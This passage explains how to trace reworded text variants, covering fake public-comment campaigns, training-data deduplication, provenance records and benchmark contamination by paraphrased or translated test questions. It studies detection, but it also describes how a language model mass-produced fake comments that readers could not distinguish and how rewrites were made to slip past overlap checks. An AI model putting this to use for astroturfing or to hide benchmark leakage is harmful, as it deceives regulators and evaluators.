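Even so, the text could not show that the commenters had been impersonated, because campaigns often legitimately send form letters on behalf of people who agreed to sign them. Establishing fraud required finding out where the names came from.

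### From the template to the sender

The FCC had let organisations upload comments in bulk, and its records often showed who had done so. BuzzFeed News obtained these records and checked large samples of the email addresses against known data breaches. Media Bridge, a political consultancy, had uploaded a group of 1.9 million comments, which included the 1.3 million that Kao had found. In this group, 94% of the addresses came from a single breach, of Modern Business Solutions. No other large uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%.

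Media Bridge denied fraud and argued that most Americans' details appear in some breach, so a high match rate is a sign of genuine data. But in a check of 100 comments, the names and street addresses matched the stolen file exactly, down to underscores in place of spaces. Most of the remaining 6% reused names and addresses from a consultation on cable television boxes a year earlier. Of about 100,000 names and addresses on those older comments, 99.9% reappeared on Media Bridge's net neutrality comments.

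The Attorney General later confirmed this account, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. An advertising firm, which BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital, had copied the names of about 1.4 million people from the stolen records and about 100,000 from the earlier consultation. Each templated comment therefore had two source records, a template for its wording and a database entry for its name. Kao's clustering recovered the templates, and the upload records led to the database entries.

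Timing is another such clue. Pew Research Center (2017) counted nine occasions on which more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

### Weiss's experiment with a language model

Kao treated the remaining 800,000 comments as the public's real opinion, read a random sample of 1,000 and found only three that clearly favoured repeal. This approach was reasonable in 2017, when mass-produced fakes came from templates, but it fails if a program can write each comment from scratch.

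Max Weiss tested this in October 2019 on a federal consultation about Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss took 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar plans, replaced the names of other states with Idaho, and used the comments to train the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

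A program filed all 1,001 fake comments over four days, with random pauses between them. The website blocked Weiss's computer after 897, and the rest went through 20 other internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The fake comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 received. Weiss had put an identifying tag on each one and withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

Weiss then recruited online readers and gave them a screening test with six easy examples, which 108 of 198 passed. Each of the 108 judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 fake and 50 presumably human ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They labelled 69% of the fake comments and 67% of the human ones as human. Several human comments looked suspicious because they contained typing errors or leftover instructions such as "[Insert Comment Here]".

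Weiss had picked the best half of the output by hand, and readers spent only about 13.5 seconds on each comment, so the test somewhat favored the model. A bigger limitation for tracing is that readers judged comments one at a time, while Kao found a family of comments by comparing them. Comparison might have worked here too, since two of Weiss's published examples begin with the same twenty-word sentence, which even a 13-word overlap rule would catch. The model may have picked up the sentence from a campaign letter, because Weiss had split such letters into single sentences for training. Current models can easily avoid such repetition.

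### Campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten. The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. GovTech republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

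It is not certain that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the comments in the other recent cases.

| Campaign | What exposed it | Evidence from the text |
|---|---|---|
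| Gas heaters, Los Angeles area, 2025 | one CiviClick address sent emails under several names; three people denied writing | one email thanked the agency's head for opposing the agency's own rule |
| Gas pipeline, North Carolina, 2025 (CiviClick) | two county commissioners replied to emails and learned that the named constituents had not sent them | none reported |
| Air quality rules, San Francisco Bay Area, 2025 (Speak4, which also advertises AI) | ten people denied writing | none reported |
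| Retirement savings rule, federal, 2026 | five denials; names of dead people | nearly 12,000 comments from five templates |

The last case is an old-fashioned template campaign. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the supportive comments came without signatures or personal details. Reporters asked more than two dozen firms and groups that backed the rule, and none could say who had sent the comments. The text can therefore make it obvious that comments belong to one family without revealing who sent them.

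A denial is strong evidence that an individual comment is fake, but denials are hard to gather in bulk. The Los Angeles agency contacted 172 people and heard from five. Two confirmed their emails and three denied sending them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%. The agency concluded that it could not judge the whole batch.

### When only the argument is shared

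A campaign could give a language model the argument behind the third row of the template above and ask for a new comment in a farmer's voice. The model might write, "My farm only got a decent connection last year. Please don't let Washington regulate that away." This comment shares no words with the template version and has no slots or fixed order. The two share only the argument that regulation harms rural users, and a real farmer who holds that opinion could write the same comment.

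An embedding would probably place the two farmers' comments close together. Kao's method would then fail in one of two ways. With strict settings, it would leave the machine-generated comments unclustered, and they would pass for independent opinions. With looser settings, it would cluster them with comments from sincere people who hold the same view.

Shared mistakes are less useful for tracing comments than for tracing manuscripts. If the campaign's brief misstates the cost of a rule, its machine-written comments may all repeat the wrong figure, but so may voters who read the campaign's leaflet. Proof that a model wrote a comment would not show that the campaign generated it, because sincere people use these tools too. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to help residents object to housing projects and sends their objections to every project under review.

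The remaining evidence is about the sender. Weiss recommended that agencies email or text each commenter a code to enter before the comment counts, and keep the contact details so they can see which comments share an address or number. In 2017 this would have sent a confirmation request to many of the 1.4 million people whose details the advertising firm had copied, and some of them would surely have complained while the consultation was still open. As Weiss concedes, a well-funded campaign could get around the check by running its own email server and creating as many addresses as it liked, although that would give investigators a trail to follow.

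## Copies and machine rewrites in web training corpora

Templates like the one behind the net neutrality comments also appear throughout the web pages that companies use to train language models. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four widely used text collections for copies. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, the 360 million web documents Google used to train its T5 model.

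To remove copies, C4's compilers had already deleted identical paragraphs, and RealNews's compilers had deleted articles whose first 100 characters matched. Neither rule catches pages that a program has filled in from a template. For example, C4 contains an advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel and a nearly identical one for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Many copies in the news collections were agency stories that several sites had published with different opening lines.

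| Collection | Content | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens inside a repeated 50-token run | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | single news sentences | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia pages | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

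Developers hold back a validation set of documents to test the model, so copies of those documents in the training set make the results look better than they should. Transformer-XL, a model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.11 on held-back sentences with a near-duplicate in training and 23.58 on the rest. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933.

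Copies also make a model more likely to reproduce its training data. Lee and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 unprompted texts from each. With the original C4, 1.9% of generated tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents from C4 cut this to 0.19%, and removing repeated runs of text cut it to 0.14%. The smaller datasets did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

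*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports further tests of these models that confirm the improvement, but it suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies. Lee and colleagues also counted only verbatim runs, so a model that restated a training page in new words would have scored zero.

### Repeated runs and suffix arrays

Lee and colleagues removed long repeated runs of text because two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote a shared source. Comparing every pair of documents to find these runs would take far too long, so they used a suffix array, which lists every ending of a text in alphabetical order.

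The word "banana" has six endings, and in alphabetical order they are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

A string that occurs twice must begin two of these endings, and sorting puts endings with the same beginning next to each other, so a program only has to compare neighbours. The endings "ana" and "anana" share "ana", the longest repeated string in the word, and "na" and "nana" share "na".

Lee and colleagues joined all of C4 into one sequence, built a sorted array of its suffixes and looked for neighbouring suffixes that began with the same 50 or more tokens. Building the array took less than 12 hours on one large machine and produced 1.5 terabytes of data. Scanning it and deleting the repeats took less than another hour. Runs shorter than ten tokens often repeat by chance, but a manual check of 25-token runs found no false matches, and they doubled that length to 50 for safety. The method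 completely misses a copy in which one token in every fifty has been changed.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Template pages need a test that tolerates small differences. Lee and colleagues used MinHash. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets* (2014), explains the method in detail.

The program first cuts each text into shingles, which are all its overlapping runs of k characters or words. If k is too small, unrelated documents look alike because each contains nearly every shingle. The textbook recommends five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Lee and colleagues used five words.

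Next, a hash function turns every shingle into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. It repeats this with many different hash functions, and the list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.

The signature is useful because two documents' minima agree with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. The clinic record and its light edit together contain 16 distinct three-word shingles, 10 of which occur in both. A hash function puts the 16 in random order. The first shingle is the minimum of every document that contains it, so the minima agree exactly when that shingle is shared, which has probability 10/16, or 0.625. With 100 hash functions, the share of minima that agree will usually fall within about 0.05 of the true similarity.

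Signatures make each comparison fast, but comparing every pair among a million documents would still take almost six days at a millionth of a second per pair. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. It divides each signature into b bands of r minima, and two documents become a candidate pair if their signatures match on every minimum in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by sorting documents into buckets according to the contents of each band, without checking the other pairs.

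If two documents have Jaccard similarity s, they agree on a whole band with probability s^r. They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that they become a candidate pair is therefore:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five minima, the probability that a pair becomes a candidate is 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8, 0.47 at 0.5, about 0.006 at 0.2 and about 0.0002 at 0.1. If every pair among a million documents had a similarity of 0.1, the program would still return about 100 million candidate pairs, so a verification step has to follow.

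To get a sharper cutoff, Lee and colleagues used 9,000 minima per document, in 450 bands of 20. (Their paper swaps the letters b and r.) The probability that two documents become a candidate pair is then 0.995 at a similarity of 0.8 and only 0.0004 at 0.5. They required each candidate pair to have an exact Jaccard similarity above 0.8, and then an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity depends on how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

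### How rewording defeats the fingerprint

Paraphrasing moves a pair down this curve quickly because each changed word changes every shingle that contains it. The table shows this effect for five-word shingles when words are replaced at regular intervals in a long document.

| Words replaced | Jaccard similarity | Candidate with 20 bands of 5 | Candidate with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 0.78 | 99.9% | 95% |
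| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 8% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A language model asked for a paraphrase usually changes much more than one word in five. Changing b and r can't fix this, because the formula always gives zero when s is zero.

Unrelated documents can also score higher than real variants. *Agent-R²* (2026), which describes an audit of machine-made training tasks, reports a similarity of 0.36 between two issues of the US Treasury Bulletin, measured on runs of five words. A document with one word in ten replaced scores slightly lower against its original.

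SimHash is another fingerprint for finding near-duplicates. It hashes each shingle to a string of, for example, 64 bits, then sets each bit of the document's fingerprint to the more common value at that position across all the shingles. Documents that share most of their shingles get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. A SimHash fingerprint is much smaller than a MinHash signature, but it depends on the same shingles, so it also fails to detect thorough paraphrases.

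### Deduplicating by meaning

SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares embeddings instead of words. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used this approach on video. The team computed an embedding of each clip, grouped the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, and measured distances only between clips in the same cluster. It kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates. Deduplication removed about 30% of the training data.

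The clusters serve as blocks, so the program compares only items in the same cluster. In a collection of 100 million items, 10,000 equal clusters cut the number of comparisons from 5 quadrillion to 500 billion. As with any blocking rule, the program misses pairs that are split between clusters. A neural network also has to process every document first, and the embeddings take up a lot of space. Embeddings for the 97 billion web documents that the Reflection Team collected for Beam would need about 300 terabytes at 768 numbers per document.

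Choosing the similarity threshold is harder. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, existing systems usually delete everything above a fixed cosine similarity, such as 0.95. Its team found clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, some made up almost entirely of duplicates, so deleting by meaning is useful. But a fixed cutoff also deleted valuable technical pages that merely resembled others. For pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, the team used a weighted vote instead, which kept many more of these pages.

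In the *Agent-R²* audit, a paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to its original, so a cutoff of 0.95 would have missed it. But with the models Sha and colleagues tried, even a cutoff of 0.9 flagged many instructions that were not duplicates, so a cutoff low enough to catch paraphrases may often delete independent documents too.

### Families made on purpose

Some producers of training data now create families of variants deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice grew. The 2024 project WRAP used a language model to rephrase web pages in several styles. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset extended this to two trillion tokens, with prompts for questions and answers, a textbook-like passage, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase or a list of facts. Developers do this because the supply of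 new web text is levelling off and a model can learn more from a good rewrite than from the original page.

Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting prompts by training small models on equal parts rewritten and original text, then averaging each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
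| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, a curated web collection with no rewrites | 13.77 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |

The formats that helped most also move furthest from the original page, which makes the rewrites harder to trace. Niklaus and colleagues used the four successful formats to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 1.35 billion rewritten texts.

One example starts from a web page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. The "maths problem" is a question about who Williams was, with an answer. The table lists celebrity clients, and the tutorial summarises Williams's career, with a title and an abstract. These versions share names and dates but little wording. The table and the tutorial both count the comedian Ellen DeGeneres among Williams's clients, although Williams died in 1980, when DeGeneres was 21. Philologists look for shared mistakes like this, but the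 evidence is weaker here because one model wrote both versions and could have misread the same sentence twice.

The rewriting model can also make unrelated texts look alike. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3 write maths problems from 10,000 pages, 7,619 of the results opened with the same ten characters. In a smaller sample, 115 out of 1,000 began with identical introductory text. A search for short runs of shared text could link two of these results even though they come from different pages, and could miss two versions of the same page.

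Developers deduplicate training data to keep a model from training repeatedly on the same wording and memorizing it, not to remove deliberate variants. A table made from an article repeats little of the article's wording, and the developer has paid to produce it. Removing the table would defeat the purpose of making it, so it makes more sense to deduplicate the source pages before rewriting them.

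A low duplicate count in a synthetic corpus is weak evidence of how many families it contains. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that MinHash found only 1,729 near-duplicates in 159.6 million machine-written science and engineering documents, and cites this as confirmation that the content is highly diverse. But the check used runs of 60, which two differently worded versions of one explanation would almost never share, so a corpus with a hundred versions of every source could produce the same result.

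### More variants or more sources

In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model gains from more material based on the same source during fine-tuning, the extra training a finished model receives for a particular task. They had a strong model write up to 32 correct answers to each of 1,833 maths questions and 2,010 physics questions, then fine-tuned a smaller model on the answers.

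To explain what they expected, Guo and colleagues treat a source as a collection of features, such as a useful step of reasoning. If a feature appears in an answer with probability q, it is still missing after r answers with probability (1 − q)^r. A feature that appears in half of all answers has only a 6% chance of being missing after four answers. One that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of being missing even after 32. Early answers therefore cover the common features, and later ones mostly repeat them. If rare features are numerous enough, the accuracy P after r answers per question is approximately:

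P(r) ≈ P∞ − A r^(−α)

P∞ is the highest accuracy this source can produce, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Curves fitted to the results for up to 16 answers predicted the accuracy with 32 answers well. A stronger answer-writing model raised P∞, so "source" here includes both the model and the questions.

Guo and colleagues then compared training sets of the same size drawn from different numbers of questions. On physics, using all the questions beat using a half or a quarter of them with more answers each, at every size. On maths, the choice made little difference for small training sets, but using all the questions worked better for large ones. They also had the strong model write new questions based on the old ones, but for the same number of examples, these were less useful than more answers to the original questions.

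These results may not carry over to pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, because new answers to exam questions differ from rewritten web pages. Niklaus and colleagues studied pretraining and held the total amount of text constant. Scores rose from 15.1 when 10% of the text was rewritten to 16.8 at 60%, then stayed roughly level up to 90%. Without any original text, scores fell, for example from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials. These experiments varied the format and proportion of rewrites, so they don't show whether a fourth version of one page is as useful as a first version of another.

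The harm from duplicates may depend on the size of the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan et al., 2026) found that small models respond to shared words during training, while larger ones respond increasingly to shared meaning. To a capable model, a translation works much like an exact copy. Training on a limited pool of documents did mild harm to small models and rapidly increasing harm to larger ones. The largest model that Niklaus and colleagues trained had 6.2 billion parameters, so their results may understate how much large families of variants harm the larger models that leading developers train.

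Some synthetic texts have several sources. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 textbooks at Tencent, with up to 48 versions for each of about 15,000 disciplines. A model wrote each section from ten passages drawn from a set that earlier steps had retrieved and sorted by topic. A trace from one of these sections should lead to ten source records, so a program that returns only the closest match would miss nine. Models trained on these books did slightly better than models trained on independent rewrites of the retrieved documents.

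### What a 10-gram audit can miss

A test question on a web page may also appear in every rewrite of that page. Niklaus and colleagues checked for this by flagging any document that shared a 10-gram with an item from their benchmarks. In the worst combination of prompt and model, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. Rewritten text averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the original web pages.

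They present the lower rate, 0.057%, as evidence that rewriting does not amplify contamination. But rewriting breaks up runs of ten words whether or not it removes the question, so the rate would probably have fallen even if every leaked question had survived in substance. For example, if a model turns a page with a leaked question into a table, the wording disappears but the facts needed to answer the question remain. The rate measures matching wording, and some of the matches may be accidental. The *QVAC Genesis III* team inspected 190 apparent matches with one benchmark by hand and found that all were false.

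A similar search of Tao and colleagues' textbooks flagged about 0.07% of tokens. They conclude, more cautiously, that verbatim leakage is unlikely to explain their gains.

### Storing the source when the variant is made

Whoever generates a rewrite knows its source and can record it. A 16-byte identifier for each of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion texts would take about 22 gigabytes, roughly 1% of the space the texts need. Finding all the texts from one source would then be a lookup, which needs no similarity threshold and works however heavily the texts were reworded.

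The identifier has to point to something that still exists. For their published examples, Niklaus and colleagues give the path of a file in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A file path is safer than a web address, whose contents may change. But each file holds thousands of pages, so a complete record would also need the page's position in the file.

Dataset producers need to store each output with a link to its source, as well as the instructions for making the dataset. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating synthetic data, which records how each field depends on the others and can keep a trace of the model's messages. Greco and colleagues warn that a model on an outside service can change without notice, so the same instructions may later produce different text.

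Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, explain why a missing link can be impossible to restore. Suppose that two different sources could each have produced the same item, and that the database holds only the item and what happened to it afterwards. Both histories leave identical records, so no later analysis can tell them apart. They recommend recording at least:

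- the source, and how the producer selected it
- the versions of the model, prompt and code, and the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is
- whether the item passed the filters
- which training sets include the item

They also recommend labelling each link by type, so that "generated from" is not confused with "matched to". A similarity search can only establish a "matched to" link.

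Chang and Zhu applied these standards to their own company's pipeline, which makes synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers handing over a shift. The stored links were good enough to keep all recordings based on the same scenario on one side of the train-test split. But the exact origin of the recordings was uncertain because the pipeline had saved model names without versions, had not saved which speech software made each clip, and had merged files in a way that hid some of the scenarios.

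These gaps arose inside one small project, and they are likely to be worse when data passes between organisations. A company might publish rewritten pages with their identifiers. A second company might then download only the text, mix it with other collections, shuffle it and publish the result under its own numbering. If a third company has a model rewrite that mixture, it can trace its texts only as far as the mixture, even though no company did anything improper.

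Information about cleaning can get lost in the same way. *MultiSynt/MT* removed test questions from the English documents for its own training experiment, but not from the translated corpus it released. Anyone who reads about the cleaning and downloads the corpus could easily assume that the test questions were removed from it too.

Without stored links, people have to trace a variant from its text, which may not be enough even to identify the model that wrote it. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Identifying a source page relies on content, which survives rewriting better than style does, but the search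 has billions of candidates instead of seven, and many of them will have the same content if the source is a news story or a recipe.

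## The 2023 experiment with rephrased test questions

In 2023, most developers who searched their training data for test questions looked for shared runs of text. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions, measured how much the models' scores rose on the originals, and checked which search methods could find the reworded versions.

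The experiment used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems, MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks.

### Janet's ducks

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income, which is $18. The rephrased version keeps every number and changes most of the wording.

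| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "lay 16 eggs per day" | "produce 16 eggs each day" |
| "eats three for breakfast every morning" | "consumes three of them for her morning meal" |
| "sells the remainder" | "The remaining eggs are sold" |
| "How much in dollars does she make" | "What is the daily amount in dollars that she earns" |

The original has 48 distinct runs of three words and the rewrite has 52. They share five: "muffins for her", "for her friends", "for $2 per", "at the farmers'" and "the farmers' market". Their Jaccard similarity is therefore:

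J = 5 / (48 + 52 − 5) = 5/95 ≈ 0.05

The two versions share 24 of 55 single words, for a score of 0.44, which is below the usual near-duplicate cutoff of about 0.8. Their longest shared run is four words, or 25 characters with spaces, so both of OpenAI's rules would miss the rewrite, as would a rule that looks for 10-word runs.

### What training on the rewrites did

Yang and colleagues asked a strong language model to reword each test question without changing its meaning. For programming tasks, they also asked it to rename variables, swap one kind of loop for another, insert commands that do nothing and, where possible, use a different algorithm. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 models, or the CodeLlama versions for programming, on the reworded questions. The names 7B and 13B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

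| Benchmark | Model | Score before (%) | After training on English or Python rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |

The models trained on the original questions scored 100% in every case. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, scored 67.0% on HumanEval, so both small models appeared to beat it.

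The MMLU scores in the table come from a version that reworded only the questions, not the answer options. When Yang and colleagues reworded both, the scores were 82.0% and 85.9%, still far above the starting points.

These gains are close to the largest that leaked rewrites could produce. On MMLU, the models trained on the whole rewritten test 16 times, or about 225,000 questions. In a real training corpus, a few leaked questions are scattered among millions of unrelated documents. The experiment shows that a model can learn an answer from one wording and use it on another, but not how much a typical leak adds. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) reports gains of 10 to 11 percentage points at realistic rates of contamination.

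Very small models may not be able to apply an answer learned from one wording of a question to another. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with exact copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored near the baseline. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems, no model solved more than 0.04% of them, however many copies it had trained on.

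Schaeffer and colleagues trained on originals and tested on rewrites, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues did, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Model size probably explains much of the difference between them, since the smallest Llama 2 model is about 20 times larger than Schaeffer and colleagues' largest. This would fit the finding of *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that larger models respond more to shared meaning.

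### Translation as a variant

Training on translated test questions can also inflate scores. Yang and colleagues translated MMLU into Chinese, trained models on the translation, and tested them in English. When they translated both the questions and the options, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 45.3% to 74.3% and Llama 2 13B's from 54.8% to 80.9%.

Yang and colleagues also translated the HumanEval solutions into C, but training on these versions raised scores on the original Python tasks by only about 12 points. CodeLlama 13B scored 67.1% after training on versions in five programming languages at once, compared with 81.1% after training on rewrites in Python.

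In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with seven human languages. They trained two models on translated test questions and then tested them on the English originals. The table shows the results for Meta's LLaMA3-8B.

| Training data | MMLU (%) | MathQA, maths problems (%) | ARC Challenge, science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 63.8 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
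| English originals | 98.0 | 97.8 | 91.6 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| French | 79.2 | 95.1 | 74.9 |
| German | 65.3 | 88.2 | 61.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 86.6 | 56.2 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 81.7 | 46.2 |

The effect was strongest for maths, where translation leaves the numbers unchanged, and usually stronger for European languages than for Asian ones. Some scores on the science questions fell, and Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations, since LLaMA3-8B did the translating itself.

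Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found the same with Arabic. After training on Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions, all four of their models scored 3 to 11 points higher on the English test. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, and one model did much worse, perhaps because knowing the question in advance helps less there.

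### Which methods found the rewrites

To compare search methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 question pairs. In each set, 100 pairs contained a test question and its variant, and the other 100 contained unrelated questions. The MMLU sets covered abstract algebra, sociology and US history, and the table gives the range of F1 scores across these three subjects.

| Method | MMLU, English rewrites | MMLU, Chinese translations | HumanEval, Python rewrites | HumanEval, C and JavaScript |
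|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 and 0.788 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| CodeLlama embeddings | not tested | not tested | 0.903 | 0.438 and 0.503 |
| LLM judge | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 and 0.980 |

The 10-gram rule found none of the variants. It was also unreliable on exact copies, with an F1 of 0.816 in US history and 0.926 in algebra. If it caught all 100 copies in each subject, these scores mean it also matched about 45 unrelated pairs in history and 16 in algebra. Such false matches can happen because multiple-choice questions often share their options. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions with the same four choices, "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

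On the US history questions, the multilingual embedding model's scores imply that it found 99 of the 100 Chinese translations but only about 6 of the English rewrites. Yang and colleagues note the poor result on the rewrites but don't explain it.

The LLM judge was the only method that did well on everything. Its lowest F1 score was 0.94. Since it reported no false matches, that score means it found about 89 of 100 variants.

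### Why one similarity threshold does not fit all subjects

In the experiment by Sha and colleagues, the right similarity threshold depended on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues found that it also depends on the subject, even when the embedding model stays the same.

Questions in abstract algebra use a small vocabulary of groups, subgroups and orders, so two unrelated questions can have similar embeddings. Sociology questions cover more varied topics, and their embeddings tend to be further apart. A similarity threshold of 0.8 works fairly well for algebra but misses many rewrites in sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch the sociology rewrites but also match many unrelated algebra questions.

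Long questions can also cause false matches. *Med42* (2024), a paper on a family of medical language models, removed test questions from its evaluation if their cosine similarity to a training item was above 0.8. Most of the matches were reworded versions of the same question. Others were long patient cases that shared many words but ended with different questions.

### Retrieve, then judge

Yang and colleagues avoid the threshold by using embeddings only to rank the training items. Their program, the LLM decontaminator, works as follows:

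1. Compute an embedding for every training item and every test question.
2. For each test question, find the k training items with the most similar embeddings.
3. Give the judge the test question and one of these items, and ask whether the item is a rewrite. The judge must answer "True" or "False".
4. Repeat for all k items, and record every pair that the judge marks "True".

Ranking solves the problem with subjects because each test question is compared only with its own nearest neighbours, so it doesn't matter that a good match in algebra scores higher than one in sociology. When Yang and colleagues checked MMLU against 184,000 items from FLAN, a collection of training examples, using k = 1, the judge read 14,042 pairs instead of about 2.6 billion.

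The choice of k limits what the program can find. If test question i has v_i variants in the training data, the judge sees at most k of them, so:

recall ≤ Σ min(k, v_i) / Σ v_i

Suppose nine test questions have one variant each in the training data and a tenth has 91. With k = 1, the program can find at most ten of these 100 variants. It may correctly report that ten test questions have leaked, but deleting the matches would leave 90 variants. Raising k to 10 would increase the maximum to only 19. Nearly identical copies also rank above more distant rewrites and crowd them out, so it makes sense to remove exact copies first. Another option is to repeat the search after each round of deletions until the judge finds nothing.

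The embedding model is a second limitation. In the tests on MMLU, the English model gave nearly all the Chinese translations a similarity below 0.5. In a corpus with thousands of English questions on the same subject, those questions would probably outrank the translation, so the judge would never see it. A multilingual model would help with translations but might miss English rewrites, as happened with the US history questions. The Walmart team's advice to retrieve in several dissimilar ways and merge the lists applies here too.

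### How far to trust the detection scores

The zeros for 10-gram overlap partly result from how Yang and colleagues made the variants. Their general instructions told the rewriting model not to repeat more than ten consecutive words, and the limit was five for MMLU and three for HumanEval. A program then checked each rewrite with a detector such as n-gram overlap, asked for a new one if the detector caught it, and discarded the question after too many failures. The surviving variants had therefore already passed the kind of test they were later used to evaluate.

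The zeros therefore show that a rewriter can deliberately evade an overlap check, which matters if someone is cheating. They don't show how often the check misses variants that arise by accident. A model paraphrasing without instructions to evade the check would probably also break most runs of ten words, but some would survive.

The test pairs were also much easier than those in a real search, because half of them were true matches and the unrelated pairs were random instead of nearest neighbours. The program made no false matches in 100 random pairs, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the 14,042 pairs from the MMLU search would produce about 420 false matches. The program reported only 76 matches, so its false positive rate there was at most about 0.5%, but it is unclear from the count how many of the 76 were genuine.

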